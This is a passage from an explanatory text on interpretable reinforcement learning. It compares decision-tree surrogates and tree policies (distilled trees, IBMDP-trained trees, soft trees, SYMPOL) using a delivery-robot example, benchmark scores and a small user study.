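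*Teamwork* also depends mostly on prediction. A colleague who shares a corridor with the robot wants to know whether it is about to leave for the charger, and a rough rule that is usually right is enough for that. The comparison with pets has a weak point here, because owners correct their ideas when the animal surprises them. Zhang and colleagues' system withholds an explanation when the tree and the agent disagree, which is when a colleague could correct their idea of the robot. They would have to learn from watching the robot instead.

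The defence also fits badly with the same paper's stronger claim that the path "indicates what features the agent considers important". If usefulness is the standard, a more accurate wording for users would be "the robot often charges in situations like this one", which helps them predict the robot's behaviour and doesn't assert a cause.

In debugging, even a useful approximation can lead an engineer to fix the wrong part. Suppose the robot charges too often and tree A attributes this to the battery. An engineer might recalibrate the battery gauge, which would change nothing if the network responds to the clock. In Pong, the repair worked because the researchers removed the feature that the agents actually relied on. If they had removed the ball instead, the agents would have kept following the opponent.

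The same question matters when assigning *blame* after the event. If the robot blocks a fire exit because it set off for the charger at the wrong moment, it matters whether a faulty gauge or a faulty clock was responsible, since different companies may have supplied them. Trees A and C fit the robot's past actions equally well but would implicate different suppliers. Only a test that changes one reading, or an examination of the network itself, could show which reading led the robot to set off.

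*Safety assurance* is the hardest case for the defence because it concerns conditions that the agent has not yet met. Under such conditions, trees A and C disagree and the Pong agents lost the ball. Gross and colleagues' first taxi network completed five jobs every time, as reliably as the other four networks, but it could never complete seven.

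## Using the tree itself as the policy

A surrogate path can misdescribe an action because the network chose the action. The most direct remedy is to let the tree choose instead. If an engineer replaces the delivery robot's network with tree A, the robot will charge at battery 15 and distance 25 because its program runs three tests and ends at *charge*. The path is then the whole computation, and anyone can repeat it by hand.

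Replacing the network with the tree also changes how the robot acts. It would follow the tree in all 96 test states where tree A and the network disagreed, including the 80 in which the network kept delivering on a low battery. The replacement also helps explain only later actions. If the robot blocked a fire exit last week, while the network was in control, installing a tree today does not show which reading caused the robot to do so.

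### Deploying the distilled tree

The quickest way to get a tree policy is to distil a network as before and use the resulting tree to choose actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does this by fitting trees to the recorded actions of neural networks and then pruning the trees. The fitting algorithm still determines the tests on the path, but the tree now has to obtain reward as well as match the recorded actions.

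The tree may score much lower than the network it was distilled from. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues distilled networks that scored 256 on LunarLander into trees that scored −197 at a maximum depth of 5 and −150 at a depth of 8. VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward, made little difference at these depths, with scores of −200 and −169. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term *information loss* for this kind of gap between the trained policy and the one applied.

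A small tree has few tests, and Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT* that imitation may waste them on copying the network's choices in states where doing so brings no reward. The best small tree may therefore behave quite differently from the best network. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* with a driving task. Two of the three lanes have potholes, and the third is safe but gives slightly less reward per distance travelled. A shallow tree cannot store where all the potholes are. It does poorly when it imitates an expert that switches lanes, whereas a tree of the same depth trained for reward stays in the safe lane.

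### Growing a tree by trial and error

Training a tree for reward is difficult because a small change to a threshold, such as from 20 to 20.1, usually changes no action. The training algorithm then can't calculate which direction would raise the reward. It can do this for a neural network because a slight change in a weight slightly changes the output.

Topin and colleagues get around this by making the tests part of the task. Their agent does not receive the state. For each feature, it receives only a lower and an upper bound, which start at the ends of the feature's range. At each step it either takes an ordinary action, such as *charge*, or tests one feature. A test specifies a fraction v of the feature's current interval, which gives the threshold

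t = lower + v · (upper − lower)

If the feature's true value is at most t, the upper bound moves down to t. Otherwise the lower bound moves up to t. Each test carries a small penalty, which encourages short paths. An ordinary action gives its usual reward and resets all the bounds.

Suppose the charger is never more than 200 metres away and the delivery robot has learned tree A in this way. At battery 15 and distance 25, it goes through four steps:

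| Step | Bounds on battery | Bounds on distance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 200 | test battery at v = 0.4, threshold 40 |
| 2 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 200 | test distance at v = 0.05, threshold 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 40 | 10 to 200 | test battery at v = 0.5, threshold 20 |
| 4 | 0 to 20 | 10 to 200 | charge |

The tests in the last column are the decision path, and the final bounds are its region. The policy depends only on the bounds, so if it is deterministic and has no memory, it always makes the same choice for the same bounds and is equivalent to a decision tree. To extract the tree, the engineer gives the policy the widest bounds and records its choice. If the choice is a test, the engineer queries the policy again with the updated bounds for each of the two outcomes. If it is an ordinary action, the branch ends in a leaf. The policy can be a neural network throughout training,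 and the engineer can discard the network afterwards because the tree reproduces the policy exactly.

In a crafting task with seven kinds of item, the best version of this method matched VIPER's reward with an average depth of 3.9, compared with 5.7 to 6.0 for VIPER. But hiding the state makes learning harder, since the agent must choose its first test without knowing anything about the situation. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) tried the approach on toy problems, each with 16 data points that a tree of depth 2 could sort perfectly. None of the deep-learning algorithms they tested consistently found the best tree, which they attribute mainly to errors in the networks' approximations of the policy and of future reward.

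For small problems, a program can search for the best tree directly. Xiong and colleagues' method alternates between calculating the long-run value of each state under the current tree and solving for the best tree of limited size given those values. It needs a finite list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. They report that an earlier exact method handled roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and tree depths of up to about 5 to 7, and that their own method is about ten times faster than existing approaches.

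### Soft trees have no single path

A tree can also learn by small adjustments if its tests are gradual. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, use soft tests, which send a share of each state down both branches. The share on the "yes" side is

μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ)))

where β·s is a weighted sum of the features, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The share is 0.5 at the threshold and approaches 0 or 1 on either side. For a tree with one test, the probability of action a is

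π(a|s) = μ(s) · p_yes(a) + (1 − μ(s)) · p_no(a)

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities stored in the two leaves. In a larger tree, a leaf's weight is the product of the shares on the way to it, and every leaf contributes to the result.

Here are the leaf weights for a soft version of tree A at battery 15 and distance 25. Each test uses one feature and a steepness of 0.1.

| Leaf | Action | Weight |
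|---|---|---|
| Battery over 40 | deliver | 7.6% |
| Battery at most 40, distance at most 10 | charge | 16.9% |
| Battery over 20 and at most 40, distance over 10 | deliver | 28.5% |
| Battery at most 20, distance over 10 | charge | 47.0% |

The robot charges with a probability of 63.9 per cent, and no single path produces that number. Presenting only the heaviest path as the explanation would leave out more than half of the weight. Part of the probability comes from the leaf for a charger within 10 metres, although the charger is 25 metres away.

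Silva and colleagues therefore make the tree discrete after training. In each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight, divide the threshold by that weight, and replace the gradual share with a yes-or-no result. In each leaf, they keep only the most probable action. This produces an ordinary tree with ordinary paths, but training did not optimise that tree.

Replacing the shares changes actions near the thresholds. At battery 22 and distance 12, the soft version of tree A charges with 60 per cent probability, while tree A itself always delivers. Dropping features can do more harm. Suppose the robot delivers if a soft test finds that battery − 0.8 · distance is over 0. With the charger 25 metres away, it would start charging when the battery fell to about 20 per cent. The discrete test keeps only the feature with the largest weight, which is battery, so it becomes "battery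 over 0" and the robot delivers until the battery is empty.

The loss in score from making a soft tree discrete is unpredictable. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, all the soft trees reached the maximum score of 500. Once made discrete, Silva and colleagues' tree scored 499.5 and Marton and colleagues' scored 128. Ding and colleagues' trees, which imitated a hand-written controller, scored 42.5 at a depth of 3, although one of their cascading trees still scored 497.8. On LunarLander, Silva and colleagues' tree fell from 97.9 to −88. An engineer therefore has to test the discrete tree again before using it.

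Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion by training a tree that is discrete from the start. Whenever the tree chooses an action, each test compares one feature with a threshold and gives a definite answer. The algorithm treats the tests as gradual only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. These adjustments are approximate, but the same discrete tree is used during and after training.

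### What a tree costs in reward

Marton and colleagues compared these approaches on five control tasks. Each score is the average of 25 test episodes, five for each of five training runs, and higher is better. Sizes include both tests and leaves.

| | Neural network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Soft tree made discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size | – | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 | 16.5 |
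| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 |

On CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar, a readable tree loses little or no performance. A SYMPOL tree has about 25 leaves on average and at most seven tests on a path. On LunarLander and Pendulum, the loss is large even for the best trees.

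Much of that disadvantage probably comes from testing one feature at a time, since Engelhardt and colleagues solved LunarLander with a depth-2 oblique tree, which tests combinations of features. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) also found that oblique trees were competitive with neural networks on tasks with few features, including LunarLander. The networks had only as many parameters as the trees, so the comparison doesn't show how a larger network would score.

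Trees do better where the features are categories. In one of Marton and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, and its features record which object occupies each nearby square. The SYMPOL tree scored 0.953 there, compared with 0.760 for the neural network.

Simulated robots with several joints are more demanding. In a bachelor's thesis, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) fitted trees to recorded behaviour on nine such tasks and compared them with an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Compact trees performed significantly worse than the ensemble, and trees large enough to compete with it were too large for a person to check. The thesis classes trees with up to 32 leaves as manageable and trees with up to 1,024 leaves and a depth of 20 as "transparent but hard to audit", although a single path through one of the larger trees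 has at most 20 tests.

### Whether people can follow a tree

Silva and colleagues tested whether 15 people found trees easier to use than networks. Each participant received three policies for CartPole: a discrete tree, a *decision list* (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. For each policy, they worked out by hand what the agent would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

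Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The network was easier to follow than a real one, because the researchers had reduced its weights to zeros and ones and removed its non-linear functions. When the researchers later showed them the full network, participants consistently said they would have given up if asked to use it.

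The study gives good evidence that people can carry out a small tree's computation more easily than a network's. It tested the hypotheses with ratings and times, so it does not establish that people made fewer mistakes with trees. Working out an action from a list of tests is also easier than understanding why those tests are there. A participant could correctly follow "pole angle over this value, so push right" without knowing how pushing right keeps the pole up.

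### What the path still leaves out

Even when the tree is the policy, its path can contain tests that made no difference to the action, such as tree A's distance test at battery 15. Marton and colleagues prune only tests whose outcome is already certain, so their pruning would keep the distance test. The lower levels of one of their CartPole trees, which has 59 nodes, often test the cart's position, although the task can be solved perfectly without it. Checking for minimal sufficient conditions is more valuable here than with a surrogate, because the result holds for the agent itself.

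Using the tree as the policy also does not add the agent's goal to the path. Polenciuc's trees take a target, the amount of reward still to be collected, as a feature, so their paths can include a condition on it. However, the trees' behaviour changed unpredictably when he changed the target, so such a condition does not reliably show the agent's purpose.

Reading the whole tree can still give evidence that an agent doesn't have the goal it seems to have. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to reach a target square in a grid while avoiding lava. The target and lava were always in the same places, and the agent succeeded every time. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had essentially learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and not to step into lava. When they moved the target and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents with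 neural networks. They then trained a new tree with the objects in random positions, and this agent learned to recognise the target and walk to it.

Finally, a readable tree may depend on features computed by a neural network. Ding and colleagues describe an image classifier in which a tree replaces only the last layer of a network, and the earlier layers still process the image. If the delivery robot used a similar network to estimate the distance to its charger from camera images, the decision path would include the estimate but not show how the network computed it.
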